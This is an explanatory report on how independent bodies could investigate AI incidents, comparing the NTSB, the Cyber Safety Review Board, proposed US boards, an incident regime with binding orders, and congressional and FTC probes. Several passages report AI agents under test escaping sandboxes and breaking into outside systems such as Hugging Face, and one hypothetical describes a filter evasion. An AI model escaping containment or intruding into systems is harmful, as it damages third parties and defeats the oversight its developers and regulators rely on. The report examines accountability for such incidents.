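# Independent investigation of AI incidents and its part in early collective response

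## What an incident investigation body does

An incident investigation body establishes what happened in a serious accident, and why. It is independent of the people and companies involved and of the regulators. Aviation has had such bodies for decades, and some governments have since created them for chemical plants and hospitals. Whether to create one for artificial intelligence is an open question. After a serious failure of an AI system, governments and developers have to decide what to do before they know what went wrong. An impartial investigator might give them facts to base their decisions on and some time to make them.

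An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm. Some definitions also include near misses, which could have caused harm but did not. A near miss can expose the same fault as a disaster.

### Reporting, response, investigation and enforcement

Four activities follow a serious incident, and they are easy to confuse because they overlap in time. Incident reporting means telling an authority or the public that an incident has occurred, usually within a fixed period. The first report may contain little more than a date, a place and a rough description. Incident response means stopping the incident and limiting its harm, as fire crews do on a runway and an AI company does when it disconnects a system or pauses a training run. Investigation establishes what happened and why. Enforcement applies the law to whoever broke it, through fines, lost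 licences, prosecutions or awards of damages.

A country can have incident reporting, investigation or response without the other two. If it has strict reporting duties but no investigator, it will receive many notices and have nobody to send to the scene. A company can also respond quickly and well without ever learning why its system failed.

Keeping investigation separate from enforcement takes the most effort, because both need the same witnesses. An engineer who expects her words to be used in a lawsuit has good reason to say little. Many bodies therefore run no-blame investigations, which aim to prevent a recurrence and do not assign legal fault. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) works this way. Its regulations, reproduced in FindLaw's *Nature of investigation*, describe its investigations as "fact-finding proceedings with no adverse parties". Under the U.S. Code's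 *Title 49*, nobody may use any part of a board report as evidence in a civil suit for damages, a rule that dates from 1958. The bar applies to the report that contains the board's own conclusions, including the cause. The federal regulations, in their official online edition (the eCFR), treat the investigators' factual report as a separate document. A bereaved family can still sue the airline, but its lawyers have to prove the cause without using the board's conclusions as evidence.

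A no-blame investigation can still criticize the organizations involved. The board found fault with both the aviation regulator and the US Army over the January 2025 midair collision near Washington. If an accident turns out to be a crime, the police or the FBI take over the lead, so the no-blame approach does not protect criminals.

### An NTSB investigation, step by step

The NTSB has about 400 employees and covers aviation, railways, roads, shipping and pipelines. One of its web pages puts its workload at about 1,200 aviation accidents and incidents a year, and another puts it at about 2,000. Most of these are small. The procedure is easiest to follow in a major airline crash.

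The NTSB explains in *The Investigative Process* that after it is notified of an accident, the head of the relevant transport office decides whether to launch an investigation, usually in the immediate aftermath. The board keeps a "Go Team" of specialists on a duty rota and expects them to be reachable 24 hours a day. A senior investigator, the investigator-in-charge, leads the team. Each specialist covers one defined part of the problem, such as the engines, the weather, air traffic control, or the crew's training, workload and fatigue. One of the board's five members goes along as spokesperson. A big investigation can involve more than 100 technical specialists, according to an older NTSB manual.

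The law lets Board employees enter the accident site, inspect company records and facilities, and subpoena witnesses and documents. A federal court can order people to comply and punish those who defy the order. Anyone who knowingly removes, conceals or withholds part of a crashed civil aircraft without authority faces up to ten years in prison.

An investigation body needs expertise as well as powers, and the companies under investigation hold much of that expertise. The NTSB therefore designates outside organisations as parties to its investigations, as *The Party System* describes. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying, is always a party by law. The NTSB chooses the rest, typically the airline, the pilots' and flight attendants' unions, and the manufacturers of the airframe and engines. The parties' technical staff join working groups under an NTSB investigator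 and report to the NTSB. Lawyers may not take part. A party that holds back relevant information can lose its place, but that threat has not always worked. Boeing was a party to the investigation of TWA Flight 800, which exploded off New York in 1996, and it later emerged that the company had withheld a study of flammable vapour in the fuel tanks of military 747s.

The team does not name a cause while it is on the scene. The NTSB warns reporters in *Media Resources* that determining the cause may take one to two years. Before then, investigators issue a preliminary report of the facts they have established. The usual wait for this report is about two weeks, according to *What Is the NTSB?* on the aviation website Aero Corner. If investigators find that the danger continues, they can also issue an urgent recommendation, which advises immediate action without waiting for the final report.

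The engine group may then travel to a manufacturer to watch the engine being taken apart, while the flight data and cockpit voice recorders go to the board's laboratory in Washington. Each group writes a factual report, the parties in the group check it for accuracy, and the board places it in a public file called the docket.

NTSB staff then carry out the analysis and draft the final report without the parties. The parties may submit their own view of the cause, which the board adds to the docket. For major accidents, the board members debate the draft at a public meeting where neither the parties nor the victims' families may speak to them. The five members vote on the probable cause, any changes to the draft and the recommendations (NTSB, 2024). The board aims to finish within 12 to 24 months.

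The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can recommend changes but cannot require them. Under the 1974 statute that governs the board, the Secretary of Transportation must answer each recommendation in writing within 90 days and either adopt it, adopt part of it or refuse. The Secretary must give detailed reasons for any refusal, and the public can read the reply. The NTSB's *History of The National Transportation Safety Board*, updated in August 2024, counts more than 15,500 recommendations since 1967 and reports that recipients had carried out 82 percent of those the board had closed. That rate is high for non-binding advice, but it excludes the recommendations still open at the time, roughly 2,800 by the same figures, and doesn't show how long recipients took to carry out the others.

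### Why the board can recommend but not regulate

For its first years the NTSB belonged to the Department of Transportation, as did the FAA. Because the FAA certifies aircraft and runs air traffic control, the board was regularly examining the work of its own parent department. Congress ended this arrangement in 1974. In *Public Law 93-633* (1975), the U.S. Congress reasoned that accident investigation requires continual scrutiny of the regulators and conclusions that may embarrass them, and that no agency could do this properly "unless it is totally separate and independent" from every other. The Congressional Research Service, in *Reauthorization of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)*, adds that even an honest investigation looks doubtful when it comes from inside the department whose oversight is in question. To support the board's independence, Congress also had it send its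 budget requests to Congress and the White House at the same time, and barred other agencies from requiring approval first.

The NTSB writes no rules for the same reason. If it did, it would eventually investigate an accident to which one of its own rules had contributed, and it would have a reputation to defend. The FAA regulates aviation instead. According to Airways' *How NTSB aviation accident investigations work*, the board cannot order the FAA, an airline or a manufacturer to adopt anything.

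The drawback is that an investigator can be right for years before anyone with authority acts. Most aircraft in busy American airspace must broadcast their position about once a second, but they don't have to carry ADS-B In, the equipment that would show pilots the broadcasts of nearby aircraft. The NTSB has long urged the FAA to require it. FlightGlobal's *Firing of NTSB member Todd Inman comes amid battle in Washington* reports that the FAA used to reply that the equipment was unnecessary but now supports the technology, and that Congress was still arguing over two competing bills in early 2026.

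The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has lost much of its independence from the president, which is separate from its independence from the regulator. Under the 1974 act, members serve five-year terms, no more than three of the five may come from one party, and the president could remove a member only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". President Trump dismissed the vice chair, Alvin Brown, in May 2025 and another member, Todd Inman, in March 2026. The White House accused Inman of misconduct, which he denies. Such dismissals at independent agencies were extremely unusual before 2025, according to *White House says it fired NTSB member over misconduct* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). In June 2026 the Supreme Court upheld the firing of a Federal Trade Commission member and overturned a 1935 precedent that had protected such officials, according to *Supreme Court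 cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (Texas Public Radio, 2026).

A federal judge in Washington applied that ruling to the NTSB on 31 October 2026. In *Brown v. Trump*, a case summary since updated, Krumins, Price and Abufarha (2025) report that she held that board members wield executive power, so Congress cannot shield them from removal. On this reading, the members are the president's subordinates even though the board cannot compel anyone to fix an aircraft. A new American board for AI with the same design would probably start in the same position. It could be independent of the regulator and still answer to a president with strong views about the industry.

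Other bodies have adapted the model. The US Chemical Safety Board investigates chemical accidents at fixed industrial sites such as refineries, while the NTSB covers transport. The Board looks for root causes, the underlying conditions without which an accident would not have happened, rather than the last error before it. England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body, which began work in October 2023, must by law keep what hospital staff tell it private, whereas the NTSB puts its factual material in the public docket. This may encourage staff to speak more frankly, but it leaves outsiders with less evidence for checking the conclusions.

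### What such a body could offer after an AI incident

A body like the NTSB can give a minister or chief executive who has to act after an accident a set of established facts, which people with opposed interests have already had the chance to correct. It can also give them a reason to wait, or to keep the first response small. It is easier to ground one type of aircraft for two weeks, and leave the rest flying, when a competent team is on the scene and a preliminary report is due. Because the probable cause may not be known for a year or two, this second benefit depends almost entirely on what the investigators can publish in the first weeks.

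Finally, an investigation body produces a single account that parties who distrust each other can accept. After a plane crash, the airline, the pilots' union and the manufacturer each have a motive to blame the other two. The NTSB puts them in the same working groups and has them examine the same wreckage and check the same factual report before anyone argues about the cause. They may still disagree about the cause, but they have fewer facts to dispute.

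The closest equivalent to a flight recorder in an AI incident is the transcript of an AI agent's run. An agent is an AI model that carries out tasks over many steps by using software tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. The transcript records the agent's actions and, where the developer keeps it, its written reasoning. A single incident can involve a great many transcripts, as when agents under test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. The most capable models come from a few companies known as frontier developers, which laws define by computing power or revenue. When one of their systems fails during testing, the company is likely to hold most of the evidence and much of the expertise. Boeing was in the same position after TWA 800, except that an AI company would also have the transcripts on its own servers.

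There are four main positions on how to respond to AI incidents. Some people want a standing board that investigates without assigning blame, like the NTSB. Others think advice is too weak for this industry and want investigators who can order changes or establish liability. A third group would rely on outside researchers whom the developer invites in. A fourth thinks governments and developers should act before the investigation ends, because it may end too late to prevent harm. The choice between them depends on whether incidents come to light early enough, whether findings arrive before the decisions they should inform, whether anyone can establish the causes of an AI incident at all, and whether rival governments and companies would act on the same account of it.

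## The case for a standing board that investigates without assigning blame

The proposal for a standing board is modeled more directly on aviation than the other three positions are. Its supporters want a permanent public agency that would investigate why serious AI incidents happen, publish its findings and recommend ways to prevent more. Courts would still decide who pays and regulators would write the rules.

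### Candour, skill and credibility

Suppose an engineer at an AI company gives a group of agents wider internet access than the test plan allows, because the approved setup keeps failing and everyone on her team does the same. The agents then break into another company's servers. The transcripts will show investigators what the agents did, but not that the shortcut was routine or that a colleague had complained about it months earlier. Investigators learn such things only if somebody tells them, and an engineer who expects a lawsuit will probably answer only what she is asked.

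A promise not to punish people can change that. The Aviation Safety Reporting System, through which American pilots, controllers and mechanics report their own mistakes and near misses, is good evidence. The FAA started it in 1975 and offered leniency, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over them, took over receiving the reports. NASA removes the names, and the FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. NASA has received more than two million reports, so people evidently will volunteer embarrassing information when they trust the recipient. But the waiver excludes accidents and crimes, and most of the reports concern slips that hurt nobody, so they are a poor guide to how freely a witness will talk when people have died and her employer faces a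 very large claim.

The NTSB protects witnesses less than its no-blame reputation suggests, because it usually puts interview transcripts in the public docket, where a plaintiff's lawyer can read them. A board for AI could keep interviews private, as England's health investigators must. The case for privacy is stronger in AI than in aviation, because an engineer's account of how agents escaped a test may also show an attacker how to repeat the escape.

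A permanent staff also builds skill. An investigator on her thirtieth crash knows which evidence disappears first and what to demand on the first morning. In an AI case, that might be the exact version of the model, the settings of the software around it and any server logs that the company deletes on a schedule. A panel formed after the incident has to work this out while the logs expire. Permanent investigators can also compare incidents across companies, whereas OpenAI's engineers know about failures at Google or Anthropic mainly from what those companies choose to publish.

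A proposal in Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, calls for an independent AI incident board with full-time members from government, industry and civil society. The board would begin by investigating cyberattacks. The proposal relies heavily on the argument that members need expertise in AI systems and agents, since traditional cybersecurity specialists may know little about how models behave. The board would publish its findings and could subpoena evidence. The two federal offices closest to the subject, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and an AI security centre within the National Security Agency, lack subpoena power.

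A board's findings should also be easier to trust than a company's. SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks* reports that AI companies largely investigate and report on break-ins involving their own systems, and that critics object to the conflict of interest. A company's account may be accurate, but the victim, a rival or a foreign government has no good way to tell, and the company has an interest in finding that the fault was small and that its engineers have already fixed it. A board that sells no AI and wrote none of the rules has less of a stake in what an investigation finds.

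### The CSET proposal

In March 2024 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, published *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), which proposes combining such a board with a national reporting system. Dixon and Frase found only two organisations actively collecting AI incidents of every kind, and both relied on members of the public to send in press reports. The AI Incident Database held 2,813 reports of 547 separate incidents in September 2023. The AIAAIC Repository, which also records controversies, had more than 1,100 entries in July 2023. The two projects classify harm differently, so researchers can't easily combine or compare their data.

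Both projects also miss incidents that the press misses. When a chatbot called Tessa reportedly gave bad eating advice to people seeking help from the National Eating Disorders Association, journalists wrote about it and the association took the chatbot down. But if an agent escapes a test environment inside a company's own network, newspapers may never report it.

Dixon and Frase would therefore collect reports through three channels. The law would require developers and other organisations to report certain incidents promptly. A voluntary scheme would cover incidents outside that requirement, and a citizen scheme would take reports from the public, journalists and watchdog groups. They propose all three because each leaves gaps on its own. They found that relying on voluntary reporting in American healthcare had left incidents unreported and produced data that nobody could compare. Every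 report would go to a body outside the company, in a standard format. A central authority would set the minimum requirements, and individual agencies would adapt them to their own fields.

An independent agency would then investigate the significant incidents, look for root causes and recommend safety measures. Reporting and investigation depend on each other. A government might learn from reports that forty employers' hiring systems have turned away qualified applicants, and investigators looking into two or three of those cases might find that all forty employers bought the same faulty component. Without the reports, the investigators would not know about the other cases. Dixon and Frase also suggest exploring software that would automatically record technical data about incidents, which could give investigators something like a flight recorder.

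The proposal explains why the parts belong together better than it explains how the agency would work. Dixon and Frase leave to later research which incidents organisations must report and how agencies would share the data, and they support the board mainly by citing the record of transport investigators. They also argued that the United States could still build the system while the stakes were relatively low, but warned that this opportunity was quickly disappearing. At the end of 2026 Congress had bills to consider but had not created a board.

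### The Cyber Safety Review Board, 2022 to 2025

The United States has tried something similar for cyberattacks. President Biden ordered the creation of a Cyber Safety Review Board in May 2021, and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) set it up in February 2022 on the model of the NTSB. It resembled the NTSB only loosely, with up to 20 part-time members who kept their other jobs. The director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of DHS that helps defend civilian federal networks, chose them from government and industry. Its last 15 members included officials from the FBI and the National Security Agency and security executives from Google and Microsoft.

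The board could not compel anyone to give evidence. DHS's *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023) would have put the board into law while keeping it inside DHS, and the Biden administration wanted it to have subpoena power, but Congress did not pass the bill. The board also had little control over its agenda. Biden directed it by executive order to begin with the SolarWinds affair, in which Russian hackers had entered several federal agencies through a software update, but the board never reviewed that case.

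The board started instead with Log4j, a free piece of logging software that programmers had built into a vast number of products. Researchers had disclosed a serious flaw in it in December 2021. In July 2022, about five months after it was created, the board published its report. It called the flaw "endemic" and expected vulnerable copies to stay in use for a decade or longer, although it knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure through Log4j.

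The board's second review took about eight months, from December 2022 to August 2023. It examined Lapsus$, a loose group of hackers, some of them teenagers, who had broken into well-defended companies using inexpensive methods. For example, they would take over an employee's phone number and intercept login codes sent by text message. The board urged companies to stop relying on such codes.

The third review, from August 2023 to April 2024, was the most consequential. Hackers linked to China had used a stolen Microsoft key to forge login credentials and read the email of senior American officials. The State Department, a Microsoft customer, noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. The board judged that it was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture "was inadequate and requires an overhaul". Microsoft's chief executive responded by publicly pledging to put security first.

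That report is the best evidence that a board without legal powers can still be useful. In September 2023, Microsoft told the public how the key had probably leaked. When the board questioned the company, it conceded that it had no evidence for this explanation, and it corrected its statement in March 2024. A company's own inquiry might have left the error uncorrected. But the board never established how the hackers obtained the key, and Microsoft no longer had the logs that might have shown how.

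Other experts thought the board's design was too weak to handle future incidents. *Future-Proofing the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024), a report from DFRLab at the Atlantic Council think tank, predicted that incidents would become more complex and more contested, and argued that the board needed the tools and structure to keep up.

DHS dismissed all the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board in January 2025, in the first days of President Trump's second term, along with the members of the department's other advisory committees. The board was investigating Salt Typhoon, an intrusion believed to have let the Chinese government spy on the communications of more than a million Americans, including presidential candidates. The inquiry ended without a report.

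The NTSB has had dismissals too, but when Trump removed its vice chair in May 2025, its investigators carried on with their inquiry into the midair collision near Washington and finished it. The agency is established by statute and has a budget and several hundred staff who stay when a member leaves. The Cyber Safety Review Board was created by executive order and had no investigative staff of its own, so its inquiry stopped when the members left. For an AI board, a permanent staff may matter as much as the members' formal protection from dismissal, which American courts no longer reliably enforce.

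Australia appointed its own Cyber Incident Review Board on 1 May 2026. The board does not assign blame, and it takes up a case only after the initial investigation and response are over, according to UNSW's *IFCyber director appointed to Cyber Incident Review Board* (2026). Waiting keeps the board out of the way of people trying to stop an attack, but it also means the board's findings cannot help anyone decide what to do in the incident's first days.

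### The bills before Congress

Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Texas Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, introduced a successor, the ROOT CAUSE Act, on 18 November 2026. The bill came amid a series of outages (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board amid series of tech outages*). It would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside CISA. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the board would examine significant cyber incidents that affect American organisations, identify the root causes and recommend preventive measures. The board would have no regulatory or enforcement powers.

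The board could begin an investigation only if a majority of its members voted for it. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* reports that the bill also calls for regular oversight by Congress and published criteria for choosing cases. These requirements should make it harder for a cabinet secretary to steer the board away from an awkward case, although a majority of members could still do so. The bill would also set rules on conflicts of interest, access to information and the protection of sensitive material. Neither Infosecurity Magazine nor ExecutiveGov mentions a power to subpoena evidence.

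Infosecurity Magazine reports that the board's reviews would not assign civil or criminal liability, while ExecutiveGov reports that nobody would face liability based on the board's findings. Under the first version, the board could not declare a company negligent, but a plaintiff might still be able to use its report in court. The second would come closer to the protection that the law gives to NTSB reports. This difference is central to the argument about candour, because an engineer deciding how much to tell the board would want to know which version applies.

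The board would also sit inside CISA, an agency whose work it might have to investigate. CISA orders federal agencies to fix security flaws, and a companion bill would have it help them secure the AI agents on their networks. If one of those AI agents caused a breach, the board would have to ask whether CISA's own guidance had contributed. Congress took the NTSB out of the Department of Transportation to end that kind of arrangement. A board inside CISA could start sooner, because CISA already has technical staff and contacts with the companies that suffer attacks, but it would begin with less independence than the NTSB has had since 1974.

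In September 2026, Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a bill that follows the NTSB more closely. It would create a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations, an independent, non-regulatory agency with subpoena power that would have to publish its findings. According to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*, the board would also run a voluntary, anonymised system for reporting near misses and examine failures of regulatory oversight. The president would appoint its five members and the Senate would confirm them. SC Media reports that the bill is also meant to cover cases where AI models get out of a sandbox, a sealed-off environment for testing software, and reach live systems on the internet.

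| | NTSB | Cyber Safety Review Board | ROOT CAUSE Act board | Markey bill board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place in government | Independent agency | Inside DHS | Inside CISA, which is part of DHS | Independent agency |
| Choice of members | President, with Senate approval | Director of CISA | Not reported | President, with Senate approval |
| Subpoena power | Yes | No | None reported | Yes |
| Power to order changes | No | No | No | No |

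Both proposed boards would deal mainly with cyber incidents. A chatbot that harms people through bad advice, or a hiring system that discriminates, would fall within CSET's proposal but probably outside either bill.

Neither bill is close to becoming law. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection* page lists the announcement of the ROOT CAUSE Act and, on 3 December 2026, a coming hearing on AI threats and major IT failures, but no committee vote on the bill. Both bills will lapse unless they pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them in a House with a Democratic majority. Moira Bergin, a senior Democratic aide on the House cybersecurity subcommittee, said on 2 December that members felt under pressure to respond to the outages. MeriTalk's *As AI Cyber Threat Increases, Congress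 May Act* attributes to her party plans to reverse cuts at federal agencies where possible and to hire cybersecurity staff faster, but no plan for an investigation board.

### Whether cooperation compromises the investigators

Critics see such a board's dependence on the companies it investigates as its main weakness. Under the NTSB's party system, companies that lend experts to an inquiry may soon have to defend themselves in court over the same crash. So they have a motive to steer investigators towards someone else's mistake, and they see evidence early through their place in the working groups.

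TWA Flight 800 is the standard example. All 230 people aboard the Boeing 747 died in July 1996, and investigators came to suspect that air-conditioning units under the central fuel tank had heated it and filled it with explosive vapour. Boeing had studied the heating of that tank on a military 747 for the US Air Force in 1980, but the investigators did not receive the study until 1999. Boeing said the engineers on its civilian side had not known about it. Even if that is true, it shows a weakness in the party system, which relies on companies to find what is in their own files.

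The NTSB asked RAND, a research institute, to review the party system. RAND's 1999 report, *Safety in the Skies*, found that the board needed the parties' expertise, but that the prospect of litigation gave them conflicts of interest that could compromise an investigation. It also found the NTSB's staff badly overstretched, which makes it harder for them to check what the parties tell them. The report advised the board to draw more on experts with no stake in the outcome, from places such as universities and government laboratories, but did not recommend abolishing the party system.

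Defenders of the system can point to the outcome of the TWA investigation. In December 1996, more than two years before it saw Boeing's study, the NTSB urged the FAA to reduce explosive vapour in fuel tanks. In August 2000 it named an explosion of vapour in the central tank as the probable cause. Boeing's silence deprived its investigators of useful evidence, but they had reassembled much of the aircraft from wreckage on the seabed and run their own tests on fuel. The structure of the inquiry also helps, because the parties take no part in the analysis and an airline has a strong incentive to point out a manufacturer's fault.

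This defence is less convincing for AI. A developer may hold nearly all the evidence, and investigators might never notice if it left out a batch of transcripts. Sometimes the victim has its own records. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, investigators could in principle have compared the agents' transcripts with Hugging Face's server logs. An incident that stays inside one company's network leaves no second set of records. There may also be nobody with an opposed interest to put in the working group. A rival developer would have the expertise, but it would gain from a harsh verdict and from seeing its competitor's systems.

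An AI board would still need the developer's engineers, who may be the only people who understand the tools they built. It could limit that dependence by copying the transcripts and logs at once, testing the model on its own computers and bringing in outside specialists, as RAND advised the NTSB to do. Congress could make it a crime to conceal such records, as it already has for aircraft wreckage. If the board could only ask for evidence, as the Cyber Safety Review Board did, the developer could refuse to provide even the copies.

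## The case for investigators who can order changes or establish liability

Even a board with the power to demand every transcript could only make recommendations. In aviation that is often enough, because the FAA can turn a recommendation into a rule or ground an aircraft. American AI developers have no such regulator, so a board that found a dangerous practice at one of them would have to advise the company itself, which could decline the advice.

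Advocates of stronger powers conclude that an investigation's findings change little without the power to act on them. Some want the investigating agency to be able to order changes. Others look to legislatures, consumer regulators and courts, which can force a company to produce evidence and impose penalties based on what they find. Neither group has much faith in voluntary promises. When AI executives signed safety commitments at the White House in September 2026, President Trump called the document "morally binding". *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, responded that companies could simply choose to stop being morally bound.

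### An incident regime that ends in binding orders

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, March 2025) sets out a detailed plan for an agency with such powers. Under the plan, the law would require frontier developers to take part in a three-phase system covering only the gravest dangers, such as attacks on infrastructure, biological weapons and loss of control over an AI system. Ortega wrote the paper at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour.

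In the preparatory phase, a developer must write a "national security case" before releasing a frontier model. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model does not pose a threat to national security. One claim in it might be that the model cannot help someone without security training to find and exploit a software flaw. The evidence could be an experiment in which novices who use the model do no better than novices who work alone. An incident is any event that weakens a claim in the case. If an attacker uses the model's instructions to attack an electricity substation, the developer has to report it even if the power stays on.

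This definition is meant to be quick to apply. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) defines a serious AI hazard as an event that "could plausibly lead" to harms such as a death or the disruption of critical infrastructure. An engineer on call at night may not know whether a flood of traffic aimed at a water plant meets that test, but she can compare the event with a written claim. However, a developer that claims very little will have little to report. To prevent this, Ortega suggests that the agency review each case before release and insist on broad claims, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. He leaves it to later research to determine how badly an event must damage a claim before it counts.

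In the rapid response phase, the developer must notify the agency immediately, and no later than 24 hours after discovering the incident. The developer can use an emergency phone line or a short form that describes what happened, the effects and the steps taken so far. If the danger continues, the agency coordinates containment, for example by warning an electricity company and passing the attacker's details to the police.

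The agency's main powers belong to the last phase, which Ortega calls "hardening defenses". An "intelligence-gathering" authority would let it demand documents, logs and access to the model. Most of that access would be black-box, where investigators give the model inputs and study the outputs. Some would be white-box, where they examine the model's internal workings. Ortega expects white-box access to speed up the testing, but not to reveal why a model acted as it did, since researchers have no reliable way to extract such an explanation from the internals.

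A "security-strengthening" authority would then let the agency order every developer with the same weakness to make changes, including developers that had suffered no incident.

Ortega illustrates the regime with a hypothetical attack. A criminal uses a model to write convincing fraudulent emails to employees of the electricity grid. The developer calls the agency six hours after finding out, and the agency helps the grid company protect its staff. Twenty days after the report, with the danger over, the agency starts looking for the root cause. It obtains the complete log of the attacker's exchanges with the model and finds a new way past the filter that screens requests. It also learns that the developer's security case did not cover fraudulent emails. Every developer with the same omission has to correct it, and all of them must test future models against prompts built from this incident.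 An investigator modelled on the NTSB could only have recommended these changes.

### Nuclear power, aviation and laboratories

Ortega argues that these powers are normal wherever an accident could kill thousands of people. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission investigates accidents at American nuclear plants and also writes the safety rules. After a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975, it began research that led to new fire rules in 1980. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, it stationed at least two inspectors at every plant. Laboratories that work with certain dangerous organisms must admit federal inspectors without warning. In aviation, the FAA required stronger cockpit doors after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and raised the minimum flying experience for airline co-pilots to 1,500 hours after the crash of Colgan Air Flight 3407.

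These examples support giving someone the power to order changes, but they are weaker evidence that the investigator should have it. Ortega acknowledges that aviation separates the two functions his agency would combine. The NRC combines them, but its own conduct was in question after the Three Mile Island accident, so President Carter appointed a separate commission to investigate, and it severely criticized the NRC. An AI agency that had approved a developer's security case and written the tests would be in the same position if a model passed those tests and then caused harm.

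Regulators in the precedents also acted slowly. Five years passed between the Browns Ferry fire and the new rules. Reactors run for decades, so rules that arrive five years late still protect people, but an AI developer may replace its leading model several times in five years. In Ortega's hypothetical case the agency moves from report to order much faster, though he leaves open whether a government agency would have the technical staff to do so.

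Even if AI and nuclear power have similar worst cases, the same kind of inquiry may not work for both. In either field, investigators can interview the operators and read the logs. At a nuclear plant they can also examine the equipment, but they cannot yet take an AI model apart and find the faulty component.

The proposal also covers only models that the public can use, a gap that later events made important. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 and the Medicare breach in Australia both came from agents OpenAI was running internally. Ortega notes that developers could in principle write security cases for internal use too, and a legislature that adopted his plan now would probably have to require them.

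### Senator Hawley's inquiry

Legislatures and courts can already demand evidence, so holding a company to account doesn't require a new agency. However, they do not always use this power. Members of the House of Representatives asked OpenAI to hand over its internal logs of the Hugging Face attack by 24 August 2026, and the company provided some of them on 31 August. This account comes from *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026) in Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright.

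Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, went further. As chairman of the Senate subcommittee on disaster management, he opened an investigation on 9 September with a six-page letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He asked 16 questions and set a deadline of 1 October. The questions covered every occasion since the company's founding on which its agents had broken out of a test environment or into an outside system, and why OpenAI had kept testing after it saw signs of trouble.

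Hawley relied on a review by outside researchers whom OpenAI had let in for six days, but he objected that they had been unable to question the internal model involved in 95 percent of the attack activity and that OpenAI had redacted important details. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) points out that the researchers also had not determined when OpenAI learned what its agents were doing. An inquiry into recklessness depends on that date, though a no-blame investigator might treat it as one fact among many. Hawley had already written that OpenAI knew and let the evaluations continue.

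The company publicly replied that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report, according to *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, an Associated Press story on Boston 25 News.

Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on 30 September. He invited Altman, who declined, and OpenAI said it had received the invitation only the previous Friday. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) lists the five people who testified: the heads of three AI research groups, a law professor and an executive of a cybersecurity company. None of them worked for OpenAI, so the senators heard expert advice but no testimony from anyone who had managed the tests.

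Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, wanted Congress to make developers disclose their incident logs to third parties. Paul Ohm of Georgetown University said prosecutors might struggle with attacks by AI agents because hacking laws can require proof of intent and were written with human hackers in mind. He suggested letting victims sue over such attacks. For serious injuries and deaths he favoured strict liability, under which a developer would have to pay even if it had taken every reasonable precaution, as LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*.

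The senators disagreed on what to do next. Several Republicans worried more about falling behind China, while Democrats wanted mandatory standards. Hawley's letter was a request, not a subpoena, and neither he nor OpenAI appears to have published the company's answers to the 16 questions.

The inquiry did lead to a bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, which Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced on 1 October. It would make developers criminally and civilly liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions against it. Attorneys general could also ask a court to stop such developers, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. The bill was still a proposal when the law firm Dickinson Wright discussed it in *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) on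 9 November.

Congress may soon press AI companies harder about safety incidents. Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January 2027, which gives them subpoena power (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). They have signalled that they will look into how AI companies disclose such incidents. Some House Democrats want a special committee on AI, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that incoming committee leaders are lobbying against the idea to protect their own jurisdiction.

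### The Federal Trade Commission's probe

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can sue companies over unfair or deceptive practices and can compel documents and testimony before deciding whether to sue. It opened an investigation of AI companies in the summer of 2026 and confirmed it on 30 September. Capelouto and Gold (2026) report in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* that the investigation covers OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, one of the nonprofits behind the outside review of the Hugging Face attack.

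On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic each a demand of more than 50 pages for records of safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. A central question is whether the companies took reasonable precautions against unpredictable behaviour by their models, according to The News' *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, as Curi (2026) first reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

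By 4 November the FTC had announced no action against either company and had given no date for the testimony, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). The agency has not said publicly what it has received. Even so, Anthropic warned investors, in the documents for its planned stock market listing, that the investigation could be expensive and could force it to change the design of its models. Few companies would give investors that warning about a board that could only make recommendations.

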